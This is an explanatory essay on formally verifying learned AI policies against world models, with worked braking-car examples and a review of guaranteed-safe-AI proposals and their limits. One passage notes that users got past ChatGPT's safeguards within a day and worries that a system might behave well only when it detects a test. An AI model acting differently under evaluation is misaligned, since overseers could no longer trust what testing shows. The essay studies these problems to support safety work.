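# Formal verification of learned AI policies against a world model: what can be proved and what must be assumed

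## What a proof about an AI policy says, and about what

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers and several large software companies use it routinely, and researchers have more recently applied it to AI policies. A policy is the rule that turns what an AI system observes into an action. It is usually a neural network whose parameters are learned in training rather than designed by a programmer. Such a network may steer a vehicle or run part of a chemical plant.

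The harm that people want to rule out, such as a collision, happens outside the network. A proof about collisions therefore needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the surroundings change in response to the policy's actions. The proof covers the policy's behavior in that model, and it applies to an actual road only if the model's assumptions hold there.

### Specification and verifier

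A proof also needs a specification and a verifier. The specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the world model's variables. "The gap between car and obstacle stays above zero" can serve as one if the model has a variable for the gap. The verifier is the program or procedure that proves the policy meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

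*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property. Some tools attach a proof or certificate to a "yes". In practice, a verifier for neural networks may also run out of time without reaching an answer.

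Some properties can be proved without a world model. For example, a verifier can sometimes show from the network's parameters alone that the network commands full braking for every distance reading below 45 m, because this property concerns only inputs and outputs. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that people often want to verify outcomes instead, which requires a model of the outputs' effects.

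### Proof compared with testing

Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal errors but can never show that none remain. His example was a circuit that multiplied 27-bit integers in a computer at his university. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such integers, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would multiply only a negligible fraction of those pairs in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed it to be correct for all of them. Dijkstra concluded that confidence in the circuit had to come from reasoning about its internal structure.

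The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a network that takes camera images or laser readings as input. A proof covers all inputs in a stated range at once, and Wing notes in *Trustworthy AI* (2020) that this removes the need to try them one by one. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They also worry that a system might behave well only when it detects a test.

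Tests also depend on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This inference is rather weak, because a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. It also holds only if conditions stay the same as during the test. Human drivers, for example, may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

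Unlike a proof or a simulation, a road test exposes a policy to the friction, glare and traffic actually present on the road, whether or not anybody thought to model them. Smith (1985), writing about military software in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that a simulation cannot test how well its model fits the world, because it runs on that model. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) trains a neural controller for a robot in simulation and supplies an explicit region of operation over which its safety has been statistically verified. This result is much more informative than a handful of trial runs, but how well it applies to the physical robot still depends on how accurate the simulator is.

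### The proved statement and the extra premise

The proved statement is "policy P in world model M satisfies specification S".

When the model M advances in steps, it assigns a set M(x, a) of possible next states to each state x and action a. The policy chooses the action P(x). If the policy works from sensor readings, M must also describe how the readings depend on the state. The verifier proves that S holds for every sequence of states x₀, x₁, …, x_N that begins in an agreed set of starting states and in which each next state x_{t+1} belongs to M(x_t, P(x_t)). The horizon N is the number of steps that the guarantee covers. A model of this kind, which lists possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, is called nondeterministic.

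To conclude anything about the world takes one more premise:

1. Every sequence of states that M allows under P satisfies S.
2. What actually happens, described in M's variables, is one of the sequences that M allows under P.
3. Therefore what actually happens satisfies S.

The verifier proves only that the policy satisfies the specification S in the world model M, so the result is a guarantee relative to a model. Applying it to the real system requires the premise that M covers what actually happens. This is an empirical claim, which people can support with measurements but cannot prove inside M. It includes assumptions about how the sensors behave, what state the system starts in, and whether the network in the car is the one the verifier analysed. If M contains probabilities, the proof gives a bound such as "the chance of violating S within N steps is at most one in a thousand", and the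 premise becomes that M's probabilities are right or err on the safe side.

Wing writes the same relation as E, M ⊨ P, but her letters have different meanings. E is the environment, M is the system and P is the property. She notes that anyone doing the verification must assume the descriptions of E and P are correct.

The specification can also fail to capture what people want. Smith imagines a program that factors a number C, with the specification that it return A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. A proof that the program meets its specification would be sound, even though this isn't the factorization anyone wanted.

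### A worked example

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its policy is a neural network that reads speed and distance and commands full braking once the obstacle is 43⅓ m away. The world model contains two assumptions: braking starts at most 0.5 s after the command, and the car then decelerates at 6 m/s² or more until it stops. The specification is that the car stops within 43⅓ m.

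The proof has a part about the network and a part about motion. For the network, the verifier checks that it commands full braking for every combination of speed and distance that can occur from that point on. For the motion, elementary mechanics is enough:

- distance covered during the delay: 20 × 0.5 = 10 m
- distance covered while braking: 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m
- total: 43.3 m

A shorter delay or a stronger deceleration shortens the total. The policy therefore satisfies the specification for every behaviour the model allows, including those in which the braking force varies, as long as the deceleration never drops below 6 m/s².

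In rain, the tyres can slow the car at only 4 m/s². The braking distance grows to 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m and the stopping distance to 60 m. When the car reaches the obstacle, it has been braking for 33.3 m, and the square of its speed is 20² − 2 × 4 × 33.3 ≈ 133. It hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s, or 42 km/h.

The proof contains no mistake. An engineer who ran the verifier again after the crash would get the same "yes", because a deceleration of 4 m/s² is not among the behaviours that the model allows and the verifier never considers it. What failed was the premise that the car always brakes at 6 m/s² or more. (The premise is sufficient for safety, not necessary. With the obstacle 70 m away when braking began, the car would have stopped in time on the wet road too, although the proof would not have been the reason.)

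Including the wet road in the model would fix this, but the car would then have to brake earlier. If the model's lower limit on deceleration is 4 m/s², the car must begin to brake 60 m from the obstacle. At 1 m/s², roughly what ice allows, that distance grows to 210 m, and a car that keeps so far back on a dry city street is of little use. Seshia and colleagues describe the general problem that a model allowing far more than can happen makes the verifier report so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless in practice. Choosing M is therefore a compromise between a premise that is likely to be true and a theorem that is useful.

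A model with good average accuracy can still have this problem. If it is accurate only on the nineteen dry days in twenty, it will score well on prediction, but the car will still hit the obstacle on the twentieth. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of the literature on world-model safety, Yu (2026) also argues that predictive accuracy alone does not ensure safety, because errors in observation, memory or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions.

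### Proved controllers in a real hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) reports the same kind of failure with a small racing car. The car drove along a hallway and round a right-angled corner at up to about 2.4 m/s. A neural network steered it using only LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances along laser rays. The world model consisted of equations of motion and a geometrical rule for the distance each ray should return. The researchers trained twelve networks on 21 rays each. For each network, they tried to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s if it started anywhere within a strip 20 cm wide. The verifier proved this for seven networks. It ran out of time or crashed on the other five, so whether they were safe in the model remained unknown.

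The researchers then ran each controller ten times in a real hallway of the same dimensions. Five of the seven proved controllers avoided the walls in nine runs out of ten. Of the other two, one avoided them in no runs and the other in two. The hallway had reflective surfaces, and when a ray bounced off one, the sensor registered no obstacle in that direction. The geometrical rule did not allow for this. After the researchers covered most of these surfaces, the same two controllers were safe in nine runs out of ten. They also added the fault to the model and simulated it. With five rays missing near the corner, the controller that had failed all ten real runs was safe in 24% of simulated runs.

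This is fairly direct evidence that the premise about the sensor was wrong, not the proof. It is weaker evidence that proved controllers are better than unproved ones. Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe performance in the covered hallway, but by their own counts the proved controllers were safe there in 64 of 70 runs and the unproved ones in 45 of 50, which is practically the same rate.

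### Whether the gap can be closed

Smith thought the difficulty was permanent. His main example is from October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Nobody had proved the warning software correct, but Smith argued that a proof would have made no difference, because the designers would have based both the program and the specification on a model that omitted the moon. Every model has to leave things out to be usable, but the machine acts in the whole world, including the parts the model omits. Smith added that there was no theory of how models relate to the world, and he wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

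Critics told Dijkstra that his proofs assumed perfect arithmetic, which no real computer has. He answered that a proof should state explicitly which properties it requires of the machine. For his program that computes the remainder when a number a is divided by another, the requirement was exact integer arithmetic between 0 and 2a. The proof still depends on an assumption, but one small and definite enough for somebody to check on a given computer.

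Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models on similar grounds. They argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. That seems right, and it answers the complaint that proofs are unusual in depending on assumptions. They are less convincing when they suggest that, if no sufficiently accurate model is possible, then presumably no method can ensure safety. As Smith noted, people mostly come to rely on programs because the programs have worked acceptably in their actual setting for a long time. Such a record can justify some confidence where no one has a good model, but it doesn't help where the first failure would be a catastrophe, which is the case Dalrymple and colleagues have most in mind.

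### The ambition to verify powerful AI

David Dalrymple did much to develop the proposal to do all this for AI systems far more capable than a braking controller. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under the name davidad in December 2022, he sketched a system in which AI services would help people build a formal model of the world and state what they want in the model's terms. Training would then produce a policy, and a verified algorithm would check the policy against the model before anyone deployed it.

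The plan rests on several hypotheses. The one about the world model, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that it is feasible to train a purely descriptive model that captures enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to "end the acute risk period", by which Dalrymple means the time during which advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. He also requires that a group of humans fully understand the model, as people understand existing science. The model would be infra-Bayesian, which means roughly that it would contain a set of probability distributions and that a policy would have to do well under the worst of them.

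A simpler version has become common. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie hypothesise that a simulation can be precise enough that behaviour verified inside it carries over to the real world. They drop the condition about human understanding and add one about the amount of computing needed. "Precise" is perhaps not the best word, because the inference from model to world requires the model to cover what can happen in the world. A model in which a car brakes at anything from 3 to 9 m/s² is imprecise but covers both dry and wet roads. Kolly and Segerie come close to this when they write that the set of models must be large enough that reality is not too distant from it. Whether physics, chemistry and biology can supply such a set is a question for those sciences.

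*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* turned the plan into a general framework in 2024, with Seshia and Wing among its authors. An AI system counts as "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should encode the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or some comparable assurance. The world model should include all future effects of the system that matter to the specification and, where feasible, allow more outcomes than are actually possible. This requirement makes the extra premise part of the definition, but the verifier does not show that a given world model meets it.

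The idea has since appeared in official and semi-official research plans. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research topic and describes them as still hard to build. Dalrymple took his plan to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where the *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* replaced his original sketch in early 2024. The agency has since changed the programme's direction.

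### The order of the work

Ivanov and colleagues built a model, trained a network on it, verified the network in the model and then ran the real car. A guarantee that other people will rely on takes somewhat more than this, whatever method produced the policy. For the braking car, the steps would be as follows.

1. Write the claim: which outcomes are acceptable, over what horizon, and under which operating conditions, such as a speed of at most 20 m/s on a paved road.
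2. Model the surroundings. This includes the physics of tyres and brakes and, as soon as there is traffic, the behaviour of other people.
3. Prove that the policy meets the specification in the model.
4. Measure the model error, the difference between what the model allows and what happens. Here that means brake tests on many surfaces, and they would have turned up the figure of 4 m/s².
5. Calculate what guarantee remains. At 4 m/s² the car needs 60 m from 20 m/s, but it can still stop within 43.3 m if it goes no faster than 16.7 m/s.
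6. Monitor the assumptions during use. Seshia and colleagues want designers to choose assumptions that the system can check efficiently while it runs, and Dalrymple and colleagues add a backup controller that takes over when a check fails. A car that detects a wet road could then slow to 16.7 m/s before any obstacle comes into view.

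## Writing the specification and choosing the form of the world model

The specification for the braking car was the English sentence "the car stops within 43⅓ m." A verifier needs a formula, and whoever writes it must decide what the sentence leaves open, such as how soon the car must stop.

### States to avoid, states to reach and a deadline

Many specifications for control policies require the system to stay out of a set of unsafe states at every step and to enter a goal state before the horizon ends. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this "reach-avoid" form to a car that brakes for an obstacle it sees through a camera.

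Temporal logic is a common language for such requirements. It adds to ordinary logic the operators □ ("always") and ◇ ("at some time"), and in signal temporal logic each operator carries a time interval. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, verify a braking car that must never collide and must stop no farther than a set distance from the vehicle ahead. With d for the gap, v for the speed, d_max for the set distance and T for the horizon, one way to write this is:

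□_[0,T] (d > 0) ∧ ◇_[0,T] (v = 0 ∧ d ≤ d_max)

The formula requires that the gap is greater than zero at every moment from 0 to T, and that at some moment in that period the car is at a standstill no more than d_max from the vehicle ahead. The second condition is needed because a car that never leaves its parking space would satisfy the first.

The deadline matters too, because without it no test run could show that a car had failed to stop. The car might still stop later. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that must "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions", and notes that learning a policy from objectives in traditional temporal logic is intractable in general. Logics that give less weight to later events are easier to learn from.

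Signal temporal logic also gives each run a number called its robustness, which is negative if the run violates the formula. For "the gap is always positive", robustness is the smallest gap during the run, so a car that gets no closer than 20 cm to the obstacle scores 0.2 (in metres). Geng and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on robustness for a block of starting states. If the lower bound is at least zero, the block is safe in the model. If the upper bound is negative, every run from the block violates the formula. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

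### Probability bounds and comparisons

Where the system or its surroundings behave randomly, the specification usually sets a bound on probability. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, gives the example of a requirement that the probability of an agent accessing data without prior authentication be below 0.01. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has an operator for such bounds. The specification must also define the period the bound covers. If 0.01 applies to one session and the agent runs 10,000 sessions a day, the specification allows an average of almost 100 breaches a day.

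Some harms happen whatever the system does. A limit on the probability that a patient dies would stop a medical system from treating anyone who is very ill. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (the May 2026 version of ARIA's programme thesis) therefore includes specifications that bound the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The world model must also predict what would have happened if the system had done nothing, which is often harder to check than a prediction of what will happen.

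### Contracts

A guarantee relative to a model has the shape "if the surroundings do A, the system does G". Engineers who write down both halves call the result an assume-guarantee contract. Contracts make it possible to verify a system in parts. For the braking car there could be two:

- **Sensor:** if visibility is at least 100 m, the distance reading is within 1 m of the true gap.
- **Controller:** if the reading is within 1 m of the true gap, the brakes respond within 0.5 s and the car decelerates at 6 m/s² or more, the car stops before the obstacle.

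Together they give a contract for the whole car that assumes only the visibility, the brake delay and the deceleration. The controller must command braking at a reading of 44⅓ m instead of 43⅓ m, because the reading may be 1 m too high.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe research on automatically inferring such contracts for components that nobody can specify directly. For example, no agreed formula defines when an image contains a pedestrian, although one does define a collision.

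A contract is true whenever its assumption is false, so it is easy to write a worthless one. For example, a contract that assumes every obstacle moves out of the way holds even for a car with no brakes. Under the contract "if the road always has grip, the car never collides", a car can collide at the start of a journey and still satisfy the contract if it meets an icy patch at the end. A better contract requires the guarantee to hold at each moment as long as the assumption has held until then. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a smaller specification with weaker assumptions for the backup controller of an autonomous vehicle.

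### Harms that the model has no variable for

Suppose a van is following 10 m behind the braking car. Full braking from 72 km/h may well cause a rear-end collision, but the world model has variables only for the car's own motion and the gap in front. The engineer cannot express "the van does not hit the car" in those variables, so the verifier cannot rule out the collision and will still report that the policy meets its specification. To rule it out, the engineer must add the van to the model, along with assumptions about how fast its driver reacts.

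The same limit applies to software. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows an AI-written model of a spinlock, a piece of operating-system code that lets only one thread of a program use shared data at a time. The model has two variables, one for whether the lock is taken and one for what each thread is doing. One line states that at most one thread holds the lock. The model cannot express a limit on how many milliseconds a thread may wait, because it has no clock.

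An engineer can sometimes guard indirectly against a harm that the world model omits, for example by capping the car's deceleration so that a driver behind has time to react. But the proof does not establish that this cap prevents rear-end collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies tend to fail when a capable system optimises against them. They also note that a specification forbidding "harmful" advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world.

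### Four forms of model

Suppose one day in twenty is wet, and the car decelerates at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. The four common forms of world model represent this differently and give different results for the policy that brakes at 43⅓ m.

| Form | What the model contains | Result for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 6 m/s², always | The car stops in time |
| Probabilistic | 6 m/s² with probability 0.95, 4 m/s² with probability 0.05 | Collision with probability 0.05 |
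| Nondeterministic | 6 or 4 m/s², without probabilities | No proof, because one allowed run ends in a collision |
| Set of distributions | 4 m/s² with a probability between 0.02 and 0.10 | Collision with probability at most 0.10 |

A deterministic model allows only one future for each starting state and policy, so a proof in it covers very little unless the environment is that predictable. A probabilistic model covers more, but its probabilities have to be right, including how events depend on each other. Suppose each braking has a 0.05 chance of failing. If the model treats three brakings as independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If all three happen on the same day and therefore fail or succeed together, the chance is 1 in 20.

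A nondeterministic model contains no probabilities that could be wrong, but it counts a rare behaviour as much as a common one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this form for human behaviour because they doubt that a model of people can be both accurate and understandable.

The last form is for cases where people know something about the probabilities but not their exact values. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a common version, the interval Markov decision process, which gives a lower and an upper bound for the probability of each transition between states. The verifier uses the worst values within the bounds. This protects against a misjudged probability but not against an omitted event, because the modeller still decides in advance which transitions are possible. In the paper's definition, a transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero.

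These forms reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Rain is a matter of chance, whereas the true frequency of wet days is a fact the modeller may not know. A Bayesian modeller handles this ignorance by weighting each candidate. If collision probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 seem equally likely, the overall probability is 0.06. When there is no basis for the weights, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, a cautious verifier uses the worst case, 0.10. Ammann wants the ARIA programme's modelling language to accommodate both kinds.

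Akinwande and colleagues call their model "stochastic", but their verifier uses no probabilities for conditions such as lighting. It lets each condition take any value in an interval, and the value can change at every step, twenty times a second. Real lighting rarely changes like that. Including these extra behaviours doesn't make the theorem false, but it does make it harder to prove.

### Sound abstraction and its price

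Modellers often add behaviours deliberately by using a sound abstraction, a simpler model that allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. If the detailed model can go from state x to state x′, the simpler model must be able to go from the simplified version of x to the simplified version of x′. Every run of the detailed model can therefore be matched, step by step, by a run of the simpler one. If no run of the simpler model reaches an unsafe state, no run of the detailed model does either.

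A robot moves along a row of numbered bays, always two at a time, starting from bay 0. Bay 7 is closed. A model with only two states, "even bay" and "odd bay", is a sound abstraction however long the row is. The robot starts in "even" and every move leads from "even" to "even", so it never enters bay 7.

Grouping the bays in pairs instead (0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7) also gives a sound abstraction, and it has more states. But the robot can reach the pair 6–7, and the abstraction does not distinguish bay 6 from bay 7, so the verifier reports a possible violation that cannot happen in the detailed model.

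Soundness is a relation between two models, so it gives no protection if a wheel slips and the real robot moves only one bay.

As with the wet road, allowing more behaviours in the model can reduce the number of provably safe policies but never increase it, because any policy that is safe in the larger model is also safe in the smaller one. Suppose that obstacles come into view 50 m ahead and the braking delay is still 0.5 s. If the model's minimum deceleration is 6 m/s², a policy that drives at up to 78 km/h is provably safe. At 4 m/s² the limit falls to 65 km/h, and at 1 m/s² to 34 km/h. If the model allows the brakes to fail completely, only a policy that keeps the car parked is provably safe.

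### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if somebody succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the implementation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models |
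| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

A causal model describes what would change if somebody intervened, for instance by wetting the road. One system can use a stricter model for its own hardware than for the people around it.

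Few useful specifications can reach Level 5, the top of the scale, because they would have to hold in every possible world. "The network commands full braking for every reading below 45 m" does, but "the car doesn't collide" can be false in a world where the brakes fail. Level 4 would take an extreme amount of computation, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. It would also still require some assumptions, because the laws of physics determine how a tyre grips a wet road but not whether the road is wet.

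Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Ivanov and colleagues wrote the rule for their car's laser sensor by hand, and it left out reflective surfaces. Nobody had derived the rule from the physics of light, so it would reach level 3 at most. The advantage of a hand-written model is that its author knows roughly what it assumes. For a very complex system, such as an economy, writing an accurate model entirely by hand may be impossible.

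### Programs written by AI

A language model can write the world model as a program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that such a program behaves the same way each time it runs, and that people can inspect, replay and verify it. None of this is true when a language model predicts each next state directly. Dalrymple and colleagues place AI-written programs at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

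*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written programs with a language model that predicted one state at a time, using three small simulated worlds whose exact rules were known. The programs were exactly right in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while the language model got none of its 24 runs entirely right. If a predictor has an error rate of ε per step, its chance of getting a run of t steps exactly right is about (1 − ε)^t, so one that is right 99% of the time at each step gets through 200 steps without an error in about 13% of runs.

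In that paper, "verified" means only that a program has the right form, runs without breaking certain declared conditions and, optionally, survives criticism from a second language model. When a weak language model wrote the programs, every one passed, but none had all the rules right.

Cheng and colleagues compared AI-written models with real software by recording what the software did and checking whether each recording matched a path that the model allows. This directly tests the premise that the model covers what the software does, but only for the recorded runs. The language models of 2025 did well on a spinlock and much less well on large systems such as Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement.

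Random samples can miss an important rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a board game with a tiebreak rule that decided about half of all games between competent players but only 2.5% of randomly played ones. An AI-written model without the rule could match every sampled move, yet a player that planned with it scored 40%, against about 50% for one that used the true rules. If a random game triggers a rule with probability r, the chance that N random games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. With 100 games, this chance is 8% for r = 2.5% and 99% for a rule that comes up once in 10,000 games. Giving the language model more example games didn't help, because it translated the rules it was given and failed to infer the missing one. An auditor who knows the game can notice the omission by reading the program.

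### Neural simulators as objects of proof

A neural simulator has no such text to read. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model in this sense as a learned probability distribution over the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and action. The survey lists accumulating prediction errors and poor transfer from simulation to reality among the persistent problems.

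These models also lack information that a safety proof depends on. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that they often omit operating assumptions, bounds on uncertainty, causal dependencies and safety constraints. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how safety changes when visibility drops. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, add that a generated scene can look convincing and still break the laws of physics, and that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use. The risk grows when developers train and test a vehicle in the same flawed simulator.

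A verifier can still work with a neural simulator if the network is small and has a limited role. In the braking systems of Geng and colleagues and of Akinwande and colleagues, equations describe the car's motion and a neural network replaces only the camera. The network takes the car's state and produces the image that the policy would receive. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which vary their images through random inputs with no physical meaning, so nobody can say which input values correspond to fog or low sun. Geng and colleagues argue that verifiers therefore have to allow a wide range of values, which makes the reachable sets enormous.

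They removed the random inputs so that their network produces one image per state. This made the bounds on robustness 1.9 to 69 times narrower across four control tasks. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a network leaves out the variation that makes cameras hard to verify. Their own network has a few extra inputs, each a physical quantity with a stated range. This looks like the better compromise, because the conditions the theorem covers are then explicit, and a runtime monitor could check at least some of them.

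The car's starting distances and speeds were divided into 10,000 cells. In 550 hours on a graphics processor, the verifier proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. The remaining 1,825 are undecided, nearly all because the verifier has not yet analysed them. The image network has only 29,000 parameters, and verification with a GAN of 3.86 million parameters needed more memory than the processor had.

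These results apply to a car that sees images produced by the network. Akinwande and colleagues trained the network on frames from a simulator and state that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera. Both teams trained their networks for average accuracy over many images, but a proof about the real car would need a bound on the error for every state and condition the proof covers.

### Building verification into learning

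Delgrange argues that verifying a policy only after training is too brittle for changing environments, and proposes that an agent learn its policy and world model together while a verifier checks both as they develop. The agent also estimates how far the model can be trusted in each part of the environment. Suppose the warehouse robot discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until there is more data.

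Safe policy improvement is one existing technique that fits this plan. The agent keeps every world model that is consistent with its data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. So far this works mainly for small problems with a lot of data. Methods for estimating a model's error are also limited because they often assume that the agent has explored everything or that its data will not change. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

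The agenda also includes a loop for unfamiliar situations, in which a language model writes a world model as a program in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models. A verifier checks the world model against the specification, and the language model revises it in response to any counterexample. When a corridor is blocked, the language model rewrites the specification too. This is risky because weakening the specification can make a proof succeed, and the verifier cannot check whether a revision is sensible or just makes the proof easier. Delgrange lists drift in the specification among the open problems. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and the ARIA programme is funding tools that help people audit both.

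## Modelling physics, chemistry and biology

The model of the braking car contained one law of motion and two measured numbers, and the proof took a few lines of arithmetic. Verifying a policy that runs a chemical plant or handles living material requires a model of far more complicated surroundings. People disagree about whether science can supply one.

### What a physical model must supply

Suppose a drone flying level at 10 m/s drops a parcel from a height of 20 m, and the specification is that the parcel lands on a marked strip of ground. The verifier needs four things:

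1. Laws: if air resistance is negligible, the parcel keeps its horizontal speed and accelerates downwards at a constant rate g.
2. Parameters: g is 9.81 m/s².
3. Starting conditions: the height and speed at the moment of release.
4. A computation that finishes: the fall takes √(2 × 20 / 9.81) = 2.02 s, so the parcel lands 20.2 m ahead.

The starting conditions don't have to be exact. If the altimeter may be wrong by half a metre, the verifier checks every height from 19.5 to 20.5 m and shows that the parcel lands between 19.9 and 20.4 m ahead, which is within a strip that runs from 19 to 21 m. The theorem is useful here because a small uncertainty at the start stays small. In other systems the uncertainty grows until the theorem allows almost any outcome.

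### The argument from known physics

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, holds that scientists already know the relevant physical laws. He relies on Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), which discusses the "Core Theory", a combination of the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, meaning that it specifies the range of energies and interaction strengths in which it applies. Carroll argues that once physicists have tested such a theory within a range, they can be confident that it will stay accurate there. They have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV), whereas chemical bonds involve less than 10 eV. A new force that noticeably affected ordinary matter would very probably have shown up in those experiments.

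Some cosmic rays reach the Earth with energies above the tested range, and the most energetic on record carried 3.2 × 10²⁰ eV. But such particles are rare, and a modeller can allow for their effects on a machine, such as a flipped bit in its memory, without a theory of the collision.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite Carroll in support of their most ambitious kind of world model, one proven to be a sound abstraction of physical law. The specification would also require the system to stay within the conditions where the physical theories are known to be accurate. To keep the computation manageable, they would build the model in modules, as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

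Kolly and Segerie argue that the model needs only quantum chemistry, which describes how electrons bind atoms together, and the levels above it, because a verified policy would be too cautious to interfere with exotic physics experiments. They would also include detail only where it matters. If a robot is doing a chemistry experiment, the model must cover the risk of an explosion, but otherwise it can usually ignore the microscopic level.

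Engineers already work in such layers. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) makes the theoretical case for this, arguing that a higher-level theory describes the phenomena at its own level equally well once physicists have obtained certain constants from the theory below or from data. For example, a car's deceleration of 6 m/s² corresponds to a friction coefficient of about 0.61 between tyre and road. Engineers get this coefficient from brake tests rather than deriving it from particle physics.

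### What known physics leaves open

Carroll's argument about the laws is convincing, but it gives only limited support to a proof. He claims only that physicists understand one level of description, in a limited range of conditions. Nobody can compute the motion of a car from the Core Theory, so the proof has to use a higher-level model. Evidence from particle accelerators supports that model only if somebody has derived it from the Core Theory with a known margin of error. Otherwise, the model's support comes from tests at its own level.

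The modelling failures described so far were all compatible with known physics, but the modellers misjudged which parts of it mattered. The laser beams that bounced off reflective surfaces in Ivanov and colleagues' hallway obeyed textbook optics, as did the radar signals that the moon reflected to Thule.

Scientists often cannot derive each level from the one below. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) quotes an observation that, in the physics of solids and liquids, even when scientists know the underlying theory, often the only practical way to calculate is to build a higher-level model as if they didn't know it.

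The laws at any one level also determine only part of what happens. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) points out that a theory can work well at its own level while events at other levels set the conditions under which it operates. For example, a road may become slippery because somebody nearby is washing a car.

Some critics doubt even the claim about the laws. They argue that nobody can calculate what the Standard Model implies for turbulence or the freezing of water, so a conflict between the model and these phenomena could go unnoticed. Defenders reply that each simplification leaves out specific effects whose size physicists can estimate. Gravity between water molecules, for example, is far too weak to change the freezing point. The defenders are probably right, but this does little for verification, because a verifier depends on engineers' working models,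 and both sides accept that engineers choose most of those with the help of measurements.

### Complexity and starting conditions

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of the hope that formal verification could protect against major AI threats. Among other limitations, he argued that the most worrying threats are too complex to model well enough for a strong proof, and that even with a good model, the data on starting conditions would be missing.

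His main example is the question of whether a given biological agent would harm people. He argued that a precise answer would require simulating the agent and a human body together over a period of years. For comparison, he pointed to *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), which simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple bacterial cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated.

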